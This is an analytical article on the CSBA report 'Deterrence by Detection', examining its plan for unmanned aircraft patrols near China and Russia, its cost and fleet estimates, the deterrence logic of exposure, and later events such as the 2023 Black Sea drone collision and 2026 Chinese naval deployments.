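# The CSBA report "Deterrence by Detection" on unmanned surveillance aircraft

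## What the report proposed and what it would cost

Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) proposed that the United States and its allies discourage Chinese and Russian aggression by watching both countries continuously and openly. Their report, *Deterrence by Detection*, was published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. It recommended regular patrols near China and Russia, using large unmanned aircraft of types that the United States and its allies already owned or had on order. The premise is that a state is less likely to attempt opportunistic aggression if it knows that others are watching and can publicize what it does. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim estimated that the patrols would need 92 aircraft, half of them for the Western Pacific, and would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate.

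CSBA began in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project, and budgets remain one of its main subjects. Thomas Mahnken, its president, worked on policy planning at the Pentagon from 2006 to 2009. Travis Sharp directed its budget program, and Grace Kim studied strategy in East Asia and Europe. Mahnken and Sharp returned to the subject a year later with two new co-authors, Christopher Bassler and Bryan Durkee. *Implementing Deterrence by Detection* (2021) kept the aircraft plan for the Western Pacific and added other sensors, artificial intelligence and a scheme for sharing data among allies.

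### The problem of distance

Taiwan, the disputed islands of the South and East China Seas and the Baltic states all lie close to China or Russia and an ocean away from the United States. Mahnken and colleagues feared that Beijing or Moscow could use this proximity to achieve a fait accompli, a decisive change, such as the seizure of an island, completed before the other side can react. American leaders would then have to choose between accepting the loss and escalating to reverse it. Earlier warning would give the United States and its allies time to gather enough force to prevent the seizure.

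The second, slower danger is gray-zone coercion, in which a state challenges the status quo by means short of open war. China has used fishing fleets and a maritime militia to harass its neighbors' ships, and since 2013 it has built seven artificial islands in the South China Sea. In April 2019 two Chinese fighters crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, the first to do so in about twenty years. Russia at first denied taking part in the fighting in Ukraine. Such operations are hard to identify while they unfold because the state behind them hides its role, so the response tends to come late.

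The two dangers call for different kinds of surveillance. The signs of an invasion of Taiwan would probably be missile units leaving their garrisons or amphibious forces gathering in nearby ports, which an observer could miss by looking away for a day or two. An artificial island changes over days or weeks. American surveillance at the time relied on satellites and crewed aircraft, which were expensive and in many cases covered an area only occasionally. Mahnken and colleagues thought unmanned aircraft, which the United States already had and was using elsewhere, mostly in the Middle East, were better suited to long monitoring.

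### The network and its aircraft

"Deterrence by Detection" called for a surveillance network with four qualities. It should be visible, so that China knows the aircraft are there, which reverses the usual practice in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). It should be ubiquitous, with enough aircraft that losing one or two does not leave a gap. Each aircraft should be affordable. And the network should be interoperable, so that allies can contribute aircraft and receive the combined picture from all of them. Most American agreements on sharing information were bilateral, and the report proposed an arrangement open to any willing partner. It suggested that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam might join a surveillance network even if they refused other military cooperation.

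Over time the patrols would also build up a pattern of life, a record of normal activity against which unusual activity stands out.

"Deterrence by Detection" proposed using four types of aircraft. The Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk and the Navy's MQ-4C Triton, both made by Northrop Grumman, fly at high altitude and survey wide areas. The Triton is a maritime version of the Global Hawk, with a radar that tracks and classifies ships. The Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper and the Army's smaller MQ-1C Gray Eagle, both made by General Atomics, fly lower and suit closer observation of a particular place. In the 2021 follow-up, Mahnken and colleagues described how the two classes would work together, with a high-altitude aircraft detecting something and directing a medium-altitude one to circle over it.

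All four types can stay airborne for about a day or more, and none is designed to evade radar. Many planners had therefore dismissed them for use against China or Russia. Mahnken and colleagues answered that the aircraft would do most of their work before a war began, when being easy to see is an advantage, though China might not leave them alone.

### The plan for the Western Pacific

The plan classifies surveillance by revisit rate, or how often an area is observed. A *persistent stare* is continuous. *Persistent presence* means several visits a day by aircraft that can reach any other point in the area within a few hours. *Periodic* coverage is regular enough to track slow activities such as island-building, but its timing varies so that the other side cannot predict when to hide things. *Ad hoc* coverage comes from a reserve that commanders send out when something unexpected happens.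 Each standing patrol path, or orbit, requires four aircraft flying in turn.

| Area | Revisit rate | Base | Aircraft | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spratly Islands | Persistent presence | Japan | MQ-9 | 4 |
| South China Sea | Periodic | Singapore | MQ-4C | 4 |
| Senkaku Islands | Persistent presence | Japan | MQ-9 | 4 |
| Taiwan Strait | Persistent presence | Japan | MQ-9 | 4 |
| Chinese coast | Periodic | Japan | MQ-4C and RQ-4 | 8 and 4 |
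| Reserve for surges | Ad hoc | None listed | MQ-9, MQ-4C and RQ-4 | 12, 3 and 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **46** |

The patrols counted in the table would observe the Senkakus, the Spratlys and the Taiwan Strait several times a day and the Chinese coast less often, so no area would be watched continuously. Yet "Deterrence by Detection" rests on the premise that an adversary behaves better when it knows that others watch it "constantly", and its text describes aircraft "continuously" monitoring the approaches to the Senkakus, which Japan controls and China claims. One orbit of Tritons would cover about 260,000 square nautical miles of the South China Sea. Of the 46 aircraft, 18 would be held in reserve and 28 would fly the standing patrols.

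Europe would get another 46 aircraft, flying from Poland and Italy over the Baltic region, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, with the same number in reserve.

### The annual cost

The cost estimate is based on figures the Congressional Budget Office published in 2016 for running a squadron of each type of aircraft. Mahnken and colleagues converted them to a cost per aircraft in 2019 dollars and multiplied by the number of aircraft. The last two columns below apply the same rates to the Western Pacific alone.

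| Aircraft | Yearly cost of one | Both theaters | Cost | Western Pacific | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 | $7.8m | 34 | $265m | 24 | $187m |
| MQ-4C | $25.1m | 26 | $653m | 15 | $377m |
| RQ-4 | $25.1m | 18 | $452m | 7 | $176m |
| MQ-1C | $4.3m | 14 | $60m | 0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **92** | **$1,430m** | **46** | **$739m** |

The two high-altitude types make up fewer than half of the aircraft but more than three quarters of the cost. Because they lacked data for the Triton, the authors assumed its running cost was the same as the Global Hawk's. Nearly half of the $1.4 billion depends on that assumption.

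In the 2021 follow-up, Mahnken and colleagues estimated the Western Pacific's share of the cost at about $700 million by halving the total for both theaters. The true share is a little higher. Each theater has 22 high-altitude aircraft, but the Western Pacific has 14 additional Reapers in place of Europe's 14 Gray Eagles, and each Reaper costs $3.5 million more than a Gray Eagle.

These sums cover flying and maintaining the aircraft, including indirect expenses. They do not necessarily cover data links, processing and distributing sensor data, or contractor support, which Mahnken and colleagues left outside their scope. The network would need all of these because its value lies in sharing information quickly, so the $1.4 billion for flying the aircraft is a minimum for its total cost.

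The authors added that the plan should require no new spending, since the Pentagon would pay to operate these aircraft anyway, "assuming it kept them flying." But they were writing partly to oppose Air Force plans to retire unmanned aircraft of this kind. If the Air Force would otherwise retire the aircraft and save the money, the cost of keeping them is their full operating cost.

The report's separate comparison with crewed aircraft deserves more caution. "Deterrence by Detection" puts the cost of a flying hour at $4,864 for the MQ-9, $54,922 for the RC-135, which collects electronic signals, and $109,377 for the E-8, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground. It estimates that a year of round-the-clock coverage would cost $59 million with MQ-9s and $1.8 billion with a crewed aircraft. The crewed figure is roughly $205,000 for each hour on station. If a crewed aircraft spends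 about half of every flight in transit, it would have to cost about as much per flying hour as the E-8 to reach that rate. The comparison therefore seems to be between the cheapest unmanned aircraft the report lists and the most expensive crewed one.

The $59 million figure also seems inconsistent with the main estimate, in which the four Reapers of one orbit cost $31.2 million a year. The two figures come from different sources and may count different things, but the lower figure fits a patrol that visits several times a day better than a continuous one.

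### Whether the aircraft existed

Mahnken and colleagues described the requirement as "well within reach." They calculated that if the United States supplied every aircraft, the plan would take 15 percent of its combined fleet of the four types: 14 percent of the MQ-9s, 38 percent of the MQ-4Cs, 53 percent of the RQ-4s and 6 percent of the MQ-1Cs. Their footnote lists fleets of 251 MQ-9s, 68 MQ-4Cs, 34 RQ-4s and 162 MQ-1Cs. On those numbers, the MQ-1C share is 9 percent and the overall share is 18 percent, somewhat higher than they reported but still modest.

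The claim that the aircraft would come from the existing inventory is weakest for the Triton. The figure of 68 Tritons was the number the Navy planned to buy. In 2020 the Navy had only just sent its first two to Guam, and full-rate production was still a year away. Yet Tritons account for 12 of the 28 aircraft on the proposed standing patrols in the Western Pacific, including all of the broad coverage of the South China Sea. "Deterrence by Detection" acknowledges elsewhere that some aircraft would come from purchases already under way, which is a more accurate description.

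"Deterrence by Detection" uses two fleet sizes for the Global Hawk. In one passage, 18 aircraft are 40 percent of a fleet of 45, the number the Air Force had ordered over the years. In another, they are 53 percent of 34, the number an Air Force almanac listed in 2019. The second fleet size better reflects what a commander could have used, and by that count the proposal means giving up more than half of the fleet.

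Allies could have made up part of the difference. South Korea was receiving four Global Hawks, Japan had ordered three, and Australia planned to buy seven Tritons. But South Korea bought its aircraft to watch North Korea, and Germany had canceled a Triton purchase in January 2020. The claim that the aircraft already existed was sound for the Reaper and the Gray Eagle, which make up 48 of the 92 aircraft.

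### The fleet in 2026

Since then, the Reaper has become the scarce aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that the Air Force had 182 MQ-9s at the end of fiscal 2025 and about 135 in 2026. Much of the drop came during Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which the Air Force lost 24 Reapers, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026). The fleet is now about 54 aircraft below the minimum of 189 that the Air Force had long set. The CSBA plan's 34 Reapers would take a quarter of the fleet, compared with a seventh in 2020.

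Replacing lost MQ-9s will be slow. General Atomics has closed the MQ-9A production line and would need two to three years to restart it, according to a Congressional Research Service study cited by Stassis (2026) in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a measure to limit retirements and enlarge the fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*, reports that the Air Force is speeding up plans for a cheaper, more expendable successor.

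Christopher Niemi, the general in charge of Air Force modernization, told senators that an MQ-9 Reaper can cost up to $50 million depending on its sensors, Breaking Defense reported. Mahnken and colleagues had used a figure of $12 million to $15 million per aircraft. At the higher price, and with no production line open, the Reaper fits poorly with a network that is supposed to absorb the loss of a few aircraft.

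The Air Force has retired most of its high-altitude Global Hawks, leaving fewer than the 18 in the plan. The Navy cut its intended purchase of Tritons from 68 to 27, and the plan would use 26 of those. NATO, by contrast, decided in 2026 to add up to five Tritons for maritime surveillance (Yaylali, 2026, *NATO to add up to five Northrop Grumman Triton drones*). After the Air Force and Navy cuts, the United States could no longer supply the 2020 plan from its own inventory without taking high-altitude aircraft from most other users.

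### Patrols from Japan and the Philippines

Even with smaller fleets, the American military has moved toward the kind of patrolling CSBA recommended. The fullest public account comes from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Beijing think tank critical of the flights. SCSPI's *Large U.S. UAVs Increasingly Becoming the Mainstay for Close-in Reconnaissance Against China* (2025) lists Global Hawks on Guam, Tritons on Guam and at Kadena Air Base in Okinawa, and eight Reapers at Kadena since November 2023. In August 2025 Japan's defense ministry told the Okinawan government that the Marine Corps Reapers there would stay indefinitely. Zona Militar reported that a month later the U.S. Air Force activated the first Reaper squadron in South Korea, at Kunsan.

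The 2020 plan included no bases in the Philippines. The Marine Corps has flown MQ-9s from Basa Air Base there since 2024, according to Dayton, in *Visualization*, and it sent more to the country in November 2025, according to *White House Calls China's South China Sea Claims 'Increasingly Coercive'* (2025). This improves on CSBA's original design, in which MQ-9s would fly 1,200 nautical miles from Japan to the Spratlys. At the cruising speed that SCSPI lists, that trip takes seven to eight hours each way, so the round trip uses about half of a 30-hour flight. The Philippines is much closer, so the same aircraft can spend far more of each flight watching.

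SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026) counts about 1,200 American reconnaissance flights over that sea in 2025, a moderate rise that it attributes mainly to unmanned aircraft and Philippine bases. SCSPI earlier estimated that large unmanned aircraft fly about 30 percent of American reconnaissance missions close to China. Ships have become less conspicuous over the same period. Zhang's *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines* (2026) reports that the Navy carried out two public freedom-of-navigation operations in the South China Sea in 2025, down from six in 2023.

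None of this provides the coverage in CSBA's plan, which included three Triton orbits in the Western Pacific. SCSPI logged 231 Triton flights there from 2020 to July 2025, totaling 2,200 hours, or about three months of continuous flying by one aircraft. The real total is probably higher, because SCSPI works from open sources and calls its counts incomplete, but it would have to be many times higher to match the plan.

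Conflicts elsewhere can also draw aircraft away from the patrols. *U.S. Reconnaissance Flights in the South China Sea Drop 30% in February* (2026), from the risk-analysis firm RANE, cites a count of 72 flights by land-based aircraft, crewed and unmanned, in February 2026, down from 102 in January. The Pentagon gave no reason, but RANE suggests that the build-up against Iran may explain part of the drop. CSBA had proposed taking aircraft for its patrols from theaters such as the Middle East. A crisis there can pull them back, and an adversary could time a move for when they are gone.

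### Who funds CSBA

General Atomics and Northrop Grumman, the makers of all four aircraft types, give money to CSBA. In late 2026, CSBA's website listed both among its sponsors of the past five years, and both appear in an older, undated list, CSBA's *Contributors*. Neither list gives amounts or links a sponsor to a particular study, so they do not show who paid for the 2020 report. The sponsors also include the Air Force, whose plans to retire aircraft the report opposed, and Boeing, which builds crewed surveillance aircraft.

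The report shows industry help in two places. Mahnken and colleagues credit General Atomics for the cover photographs, and they attribute the hourly flying costs to an "industry estimate" based on 2017 Pentagon data, without naming the company that supplied it. Those hourly costs underlie the comparison between $59 million and $1.8 billion, which is the report's most favorable for unmanned aircraft and the hardest to check. The $1.4 billion estimate uses Congressional Budget Office rates instead, and anyone can recalculate it.

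## Whether exposure and attribution deter aggression

The patrols are worth their cost only if surveillance changes what Chinese or Russian leaders decide to do. Mahnken and colleagues thought the logic of deterring people by watching them would be familiar to "policemen and parents." The comparison holds only if the watcher will act on what it sees, and much of the dispute is about whether it will.

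### How detection would deter

Before an attack, surveillance could give the United States and its allies time to gather forces. During the attack, live information could let commanders respond while they can still affect the outcome. Afterward, recordings could support attribution, which means establishing who carried out the act with evidence that others accept. Attribution makes denials less believable, damages the aggressor's reputation and helps other governments justify countermeasures.

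Warning and live information support deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its attack would fail. Attribution supports deterrence by punishment, which persuades a state that the punishment would outweigh the gains even if its attack succeeded.

Exposure is most obviously appealing against gray-zone coercion, where threats of major force are hard to believe. General David Berger, then the head of the Marine Corps, argued in 2021 that sending three aircraft carriers into the East China Sea would not stop China's coast guard or maritime militia from scaring away a fishing fleet. Trachtenberg (2023) quotes and rejects this argument in *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"*.

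Mahnken and colleagues wrote that detection need only be likely enough to raise doubt in the minds of an adversary's leaders. They drew this from research on cyber operations, which suggests that a defender known for skilled surveillance can discourage attackers even though it will miss some attacks. This matters for their plan because its patrols would visit most places only at intervals.

Surveillance can deter a state only if its leaders know about it, though a hidden sensor can still provide warning. Lynch and Morrison (2023) argue more broadly in *Deterrence Through AI-Enabled Detection and Attribution* that deterrence depends on capability, credibility and clear communication of both. A state that sees a surveillance aircraft learns that it is being watched, but learns much less about what the watcher would do next.

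An aircraft overhead also doesn't prove that its operators noticed anything. In the 2021 follow-up, Mahnken and colleagues considered a case in which China moves forces to test whether anyone detects them. If no reaction followed, Chinese leaders might infer that nobody had seen the movement and that they could repeat it in a real assault. Mahnken and colleagues proposed that the United States and its allies disclose some of what they see. But disclosure also helps China learn what the sensors can pick up. Once disclosures become routine, Chinese leaders may take silence after a test as a sign that it went undetected.

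"Deterrence by Detection" proposes a standard of "effective" rather than perfect detection. The standard comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, who in 1989 described how to verify treaties. Monitors could miss minor violations but had to catch any militarily significant one in time for an effective response that would deny the violator its benefit. This is a realistic standard for surveillance, but it includes the response, so a timely warning that leaders ignore does not meet it.

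### A simple model

A simple model, which does not come from CSBA, can illustrate the separate effects of detection and response. Suppose a state believes that others will detect its aggression with probability *p* and, if they detect it, will respond effectively with probability *q*. The state loses *L* if both happen and gains *G* otherwise, while doing nothing brings zero. The expected payoff from aggression is then (1 − *pq*)*G* − *pqL*, so the state expects to gain from aggression as long as *pq* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

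If *G* and *L* are both 10, the threshold is 0.5. When *q* is 0.3, better surveillance that raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases *pq* from 0.18 to 0.27, which is still too low to deter aggression. Even perfect detection would increase it only to 0.3. If *q* doubles to 0.6 while *p* stays at 0.9, *pq* rises to 0.54, which is enough to deter aggression.

Exposure may also harm the state's reputation, whether or not others respond. Let *R* be the size of this harm when others detect the act. The last column of the table gives the value *R* must exceed to deter the act.

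| Detection (*p*) | Effective response (*q*) | *p* × *q* | Payoff from aggression before *R* | *R* needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.8 | None |

When *q* is 0.6, the improvement in surveillance determines whether aggression is deterred. When *q* is 0.3, the improvement halves the reputational cost needed for deterrence, but that cost must still exceed half of the gain. If the gain were 2 and the loss stayed at 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, and every combination in the table would deter aggression. If the gain were 40, the threshold would rise to 0.8, and none of them would. The same patrols could therefore deter a minor provocation but not an attack on something the aggressor values highly.

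The model treats *p* and *q* as independent, which understates CSBA's argument. Early detection should raise *q* as well as *p*, because it gives forces time to gather. This is the best reason to expect warning to deter an invasion, though it holds only if leaders use the time.

### The historical precedents

Mahnken and colleagues offered three examples of governments using intelligence "to deter and document" hostile acts. In 1962 the United States released photographs from U-2 spy planes showing that the Soviet Union, despite its denials, was deploying nuclear missiles to Cuba. In 1987 the U.S. Navy used surveillance footage to show that Iranians were laying mines in the Persian Gulf. In June 2019 the United States released footage to document Iran's role in attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman.

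In all three cases the act was under way or complete before the evidence came out. The U-2 photographs discredited the Soviet denials, but the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba only after a naval blockade, the risk of war and a bargain over American missiles in Turkey. In 1987 American forces attacked and captured the Iranian minelayer, so force accompanied exposure from the start. The mining still continued, and less than seven months later an Iranian mine nearly sank the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*.

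The 2019 case shows how hard attribution can be even with video. Iran denied responsibility, and the foreign minister of Germany, an American ally, said the video was not enough for a final assessment. A government may doubt such evidence because it distrusts the source or because accepting it would put it under pressure to act.

The examples support the claim that surveillance can document aggression and help justify a response, but they are not evidence that it prevents aggression. Successful deterrence is harder to find in the historical record because an attack that leaders decide against usually leaves little trace. That difficulty is a reason for caution about claiming that surveillance deters.

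### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, less than two years after CSBA published its plan, was a closer test. The plan assigned four Global Hawks to an orbit over the Black Sea and central Ukraine. Mahnken and colleagues conceded that the orbit could not reverse Russia's seizure of Crimea, but wrote that it "can deter escalation or additional hybrid operations" in eastern Ukraine. They also listed signs of Russian aggression that aircraft could detect, such as forces moving into Belarus in advance and troops staying in place after an exercise ends.

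By early 2022, Russia had massed troops around Ukraine, including in Belarus. American Global Hawks flew openly in the region, and U.S. officials publicized the build-up and warned of an invasion. Russia denied that it planned one, then invaded on February 24.

In the model's terms, *p* was close to 1 and *q*, at least for a military response, was low. President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The Liberal Patriot's *The Trouble with "Integrated Deterrence"*, an opinion essay, argues that probably only stationing American combat troops there would have kept Vladimir Putin from invading. Nobody can test that claim, but threatened sanctions and near-certain exposure did not deter him.

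One defense of CSBA's concept is that the United States had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine. It has one to the Baltic states, as NATO members, and to Japan, and its treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus. Russian or Chinese leaders may expect a much stronger response in those places. The invasion of Ukraine is therefore good evidence that visible surveillance cannot make up for a weak threat of response, but it does little to show whether surveillance strengthens a credible threat. A weaker defense is that the concept addresses opportunistic aggression, whereas Russia prepared its invasion over months. An invasion of Taiwan would also take long preparation, and warning of one is among the main purposes of the Pacific patrols.

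### Publicity in the South China Sea and around Taiwan

Exposure seems better suited to countering gray-zone coercion, and the Philippines has tested it for that purpose. Since 2023 its coast guard has taken journalists on patrols and released videos of Chinese vessels blocking Philippine boats and firing water cannon at them. The cameras are close to the events and the Chinese ships carry coast guard markings, so attribution is often easy.

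The pressure continued in 2025. Militarnyi's *China Achieved Record Military Presence in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* reports that China's coast guard shifted its focus from Second Thomas Shoal to blocking Scarborough Shoal, where the number of operations doubled from 2024. The South China Sea total of 163 operations was a record.

These figures show that publicity did not stop the coercion, but they do not measure the effect of publicity, because China might have done more without it. The relative calm at Second Thomas Shoal is not clear evidence that publicity works either, since Manila and Beijing reached an arrangement on supply missions there in July 2024. A proper measurement would compare how Chinese crews behave when they know cameras are present and when they do not, and would account for changes in the number of Philippine patrols and in American support. Publicity could also work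 indirectly by persuading other governments to back the Philippines, which would make an effective response more likely even if the videos do not embarrass Beijing.

Taiwan has a longer data record. Its defense ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft nearby, including those that enter its air defense identification zone, an area beyond its territorial airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, counts 3,764 incursions into the zone that year, 22.4 percent more than in 2024. CSIS traces the higher level of activity to May 2024, when William Lai became Taiwan's president.

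Activity then fell. The monthly figures in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell 2026) add up to 2,558 flights near Taiwan in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 233 a month, even though they include aircraft that stayed outside the zone. The ministry published its counts throughout the rise and the fall, so publication alone does not explain either change. Beijing's political aims and training schedule probably matter more.

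### The Chinese deployment of autumn 2026

In early November 2026 China sent an unusually large fleet into the Western Pacific without announcing an exercise. At one point more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels were in the region, a senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters (AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). The official described the deployment as larger than Justice Mission 2025, China's last named exercise against Taiwan. On November 2 Taiwan counted 49 Chinese military aircraft, the most on any day of the year, according to Connell. But the aircraft total for November was 27 percent lower than in November 2025, so the surge was much less unusual in the air than at sea.

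Observers could see the ships but disagreed about what they were doing. The Taiwanese official called the deployment "silent intimidation" and thought China was rehearsing a blockade as well as wider operations. Taiwan's defense minister spoke of "area denial" drills, or practice at keeping other forces out. China called its aircraft carrier's part in the activity "routine" and said it was not directed at any country.

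Outside analysts also disagreed. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought China was probably conducting one large exercise to simulate isolating Taiwan, according to 洪 (2026) in *美智庫示警：解放軍動員三大戰區模擬孤立台灣*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026) likewise described one of the Chinese military's largest exercises in the region in *PLA Watch #27*. Yang (2026) concluded in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* that several overlapping operations were more likely than a single coordinated exercise.

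This disagreement matters for warning because a fleet practicing a blockade can look much like one about to impose it. A government that cannot tell them apart must either mobilize each time or risk waiting too long. The Institute for the Study of War suggested that China may want such deployments to seem routine, so that its opponents have less time to recognize preparations for a real attack. If so, China could use the pattern of life to its advantage, because a large fleet stands out less when large fleets sail often. More patrol aircraft would have produced a better count of the ships and might have detected more telling signs, such as special forces deploying or bases preparing for retaliation, but they could not have observed the decision behind the deployment.

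The episode offers some evidence that governments want to avoid the diplomatic backlash that exposure can bring. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that China's silence appeared deliberate, because it let Beijing apply pressure without provoking such a backlash. Taiwanese officials publicized the deployment, and by November 13 the number of vessels within the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines, had fallen to around 70. But the decline may have had nothing to do with the publicity. China was about to host an international summit in Shenzhen, and the exercise may simply have been ending.

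Publicity can even help the state it exposes. *Weishe on the Water* (Carraway 2026) analyzes Chinese naval exercises and deployments as instruments of *weishe*, a concept of coercion that does not fit neatly into the Western distinction between deterring an opponent and compelling one. A fleet can frighten Taiwan only if people there know about it. When officials in Taipei release ship counts, they may embarrass Beijing abroad but also help convey its threat to the Taiwanese public. For acts meant to be seen, the reputational cost in the model could be close to zero or even negative.

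### Harding's objection

Emily Harding of CSIS argued against CSBA's idea in CSIS's *Bad Idea* (2021). She said the United States had too little technical capability to detect what it needed to and too little credible will to respond.

Harding wrote that deterrence by detection requires sensors that can cover huge areas and examine details, software that can process the results, aircraft that operators can redirect at once, and ways of seeing through deception. She regarded these capabilities as "merely hypothesized" at the time. She pointed out that even CSBA's plan would cover some areas only periodically. States design gray-zone operations to escape notice, and when surveillance misses one, the state behind it learns that it can continue.

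CSIS's *Hiding and Finding* gives examples of the concealment Harding had in mind, including Russia's use of decoys and private military companies. It also mentions China's artificial islands as a product of deception, but they fit her argument about will better, because other governments could see the islands growing and did not stop the work.

Harding considered the lack of will the larger problem. Russia had repeatedly denied its actions in Crimea and eastern Ukraine and, in her view, had suffered limited consequences. She doubted that better evidence would change this, since allies inclined to believe American accusations already do and adversaries will deny them regardless. The United States can also lose a source by releasing secret intelligence, while adversaries dismiss commercial images as fake. She added that the surveillance could provoke the states being watched.

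CSBA's publications fairly answer part of this criticism. Harding wrote that deterrence by detection "assumes that detection is enough," but Mahnken and colleagues had already written that deterrence depends on detection early and clear enough "to spur an effective response," and had called their concept "far from a panacea." In the 2021 follow-up, they stated that the concept concerns the observational side of deterrence and leaves retaliation to other policies. Any threat of retaliation requires detection first, whatever weapons back it. Harding accepts this in a note at the head of her essay, which says there is "no prospect of deterrence without detection."

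Openly flown aircraft also ease her worry about secret sources. China already knows the aircraft are there, so releasing their pictures gives away less than releasing an intercepted message would. As for capability, automated analysis has improved greatly since 2021, though its false alarms create a separate problem.

The reply in "Deterrence by Detection" is weaker on the will to respond. It sets aside retaliation, the factor that did most to determine the result in Ukraine. Its most promising answer is the shared network, because the report suggests that allies might need a common picture of events before they can act together. Governments find it harder to dismiss evidence they collected together than a video from Washington. Shared evidence would help most when the dispute is over who did something, as in the Gulf of Oman, and least when everyone can see whose ships are involved and the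 question is how to respond.

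## Attacks on the aircraft and the risk of escalation

Large, slow aircraft that fly in plain sight are easy to shoot down. Mahnken and colleagues accepted this and argued that the vulnerability is useful. An attack on the patrols would be a concrete sign of aggressive intent and would put the burden of escalation on the attacker. If allies shared the surveillance network, an attack on it would amount to an attack on all of them.

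"Deterrence by Detection" also argues that losing an uncrewed aircraft is less likely to start a war, because no pilot can be killed or captured and the owner therefore has more room to choose a mild response. Its examples are two Iranian-made drones that American forces shot down over Syria in 2017 and the American Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019.

### A cheaper act and a weaker signal

These two claims are in tension. If the United States can easily tolerate losing a Reaper, China risks little by shooting one down, so a shootdown reveals little about whether China is ready to fight.

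Invented numbers, which do not come from CSBA, illustrate the problem. Suppose American leaders see a 5 percent chance that China is about to attack Taiwan, and a 90 percent chance that it would shoot down a patrol aircraft before such an attack. If shootdowns are risky for China, the chance that it would shoot one down when it was not about to attack might be 1 percent. A shootdown would then raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5 percent to 83 percent. If shootdowns carry little risk and that chance is 20 percent, the estimate rises only to 19 percent.

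The United States could make the signal clearer by threatening to retaliate for every loss. But the patrols would then lose much of the advantage of having no crew, because each shootdown would force the United States either to fight or to show that it had been bluffing.

The claim that an attack on one of the aircraft would be an attack on every member depends on treaties that a surveillance network would not create. The American treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on either country's military aircraft in the Pacific, which both governments take to include the South China Sea. The treaty with Japan covers attacks in territory that Japan administers, so it would not oblige Japan to respond if China shot down an American aircraft over international waters in the Taiwan Strait. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam, which CSBA hoped might join, have no defense treaty with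 the United States. They would be less likely to join if they had to treat the loss of an American drone as an attack on themselves.

### Iran in 2019 and the Black Sea in 2023

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a U.S. Navy RQ-4, a maritime version of the Global Hawk worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran announced the shootdown, so nobody had to prove who shot the aircraft down. But the United States said it had been in international airspace, while Iran, backed by Russia, said it had been in Iranian airspace. Responsibility for the escalation was therefore less clear than CSBA assumes.

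President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said they would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts that the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Trump said that a person aboard "would have made a big, big difference." The episode is good evidence for CSBA's second claim, though the strikes came close enough to show that the absence of a crew does not guarantee restraint. The Navy kept flying the same type of aircraft in the region until retiring it in 2022.

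An Iranian commander said that a crewed American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If he was right, Iran chose the aircraft whose loss was less likely to start a war. The American response was milder because the aircraft had no crew, but that may also have made the attack more attractive to Iran.

The collision over the Black Sea on March 14, 2023, was closer to what CSBA had in mind, because the MQ-9 was on a surveillance flight over international waters in an area the 2020 plan proposed to patrol. According to the American account, two Russian Su-27 fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had entered airspace that Russia had declared restricted.

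Two days later the Pentagon released video from the MQ-9 showing a fighter dumping fuel and, after the camera feed returned, a bent propeller blade. The recording discredited Moscow's denial, much as CSBA would have hoped. But Russia's defense minister gave the pilots awards, and the United States protested without retaliating. American flights resumed within days, but officials told CNN that the flights had moved farther south, away from Crimea, and that the greater distance reduced the quality of the intelligence. Russia thus benefited from the collision despite the video. That July, Russian fighters harassed Reapers over Syria and damaged at least one with a flare.

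### Losses over Yemen and Iran

The heaviest losses have come in wars. The Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down more than 20 MQ-9s in 2024 and 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War*. Defence Industry Europe reports that at least seven of those losses came in March and April 2025. The United States was already bombing Houthi targets, so any separate response to the loss of a drone is hard to identify. American officials told CNN in April 2025 that the losses were making it harder to judge how much damage the bombing had done.

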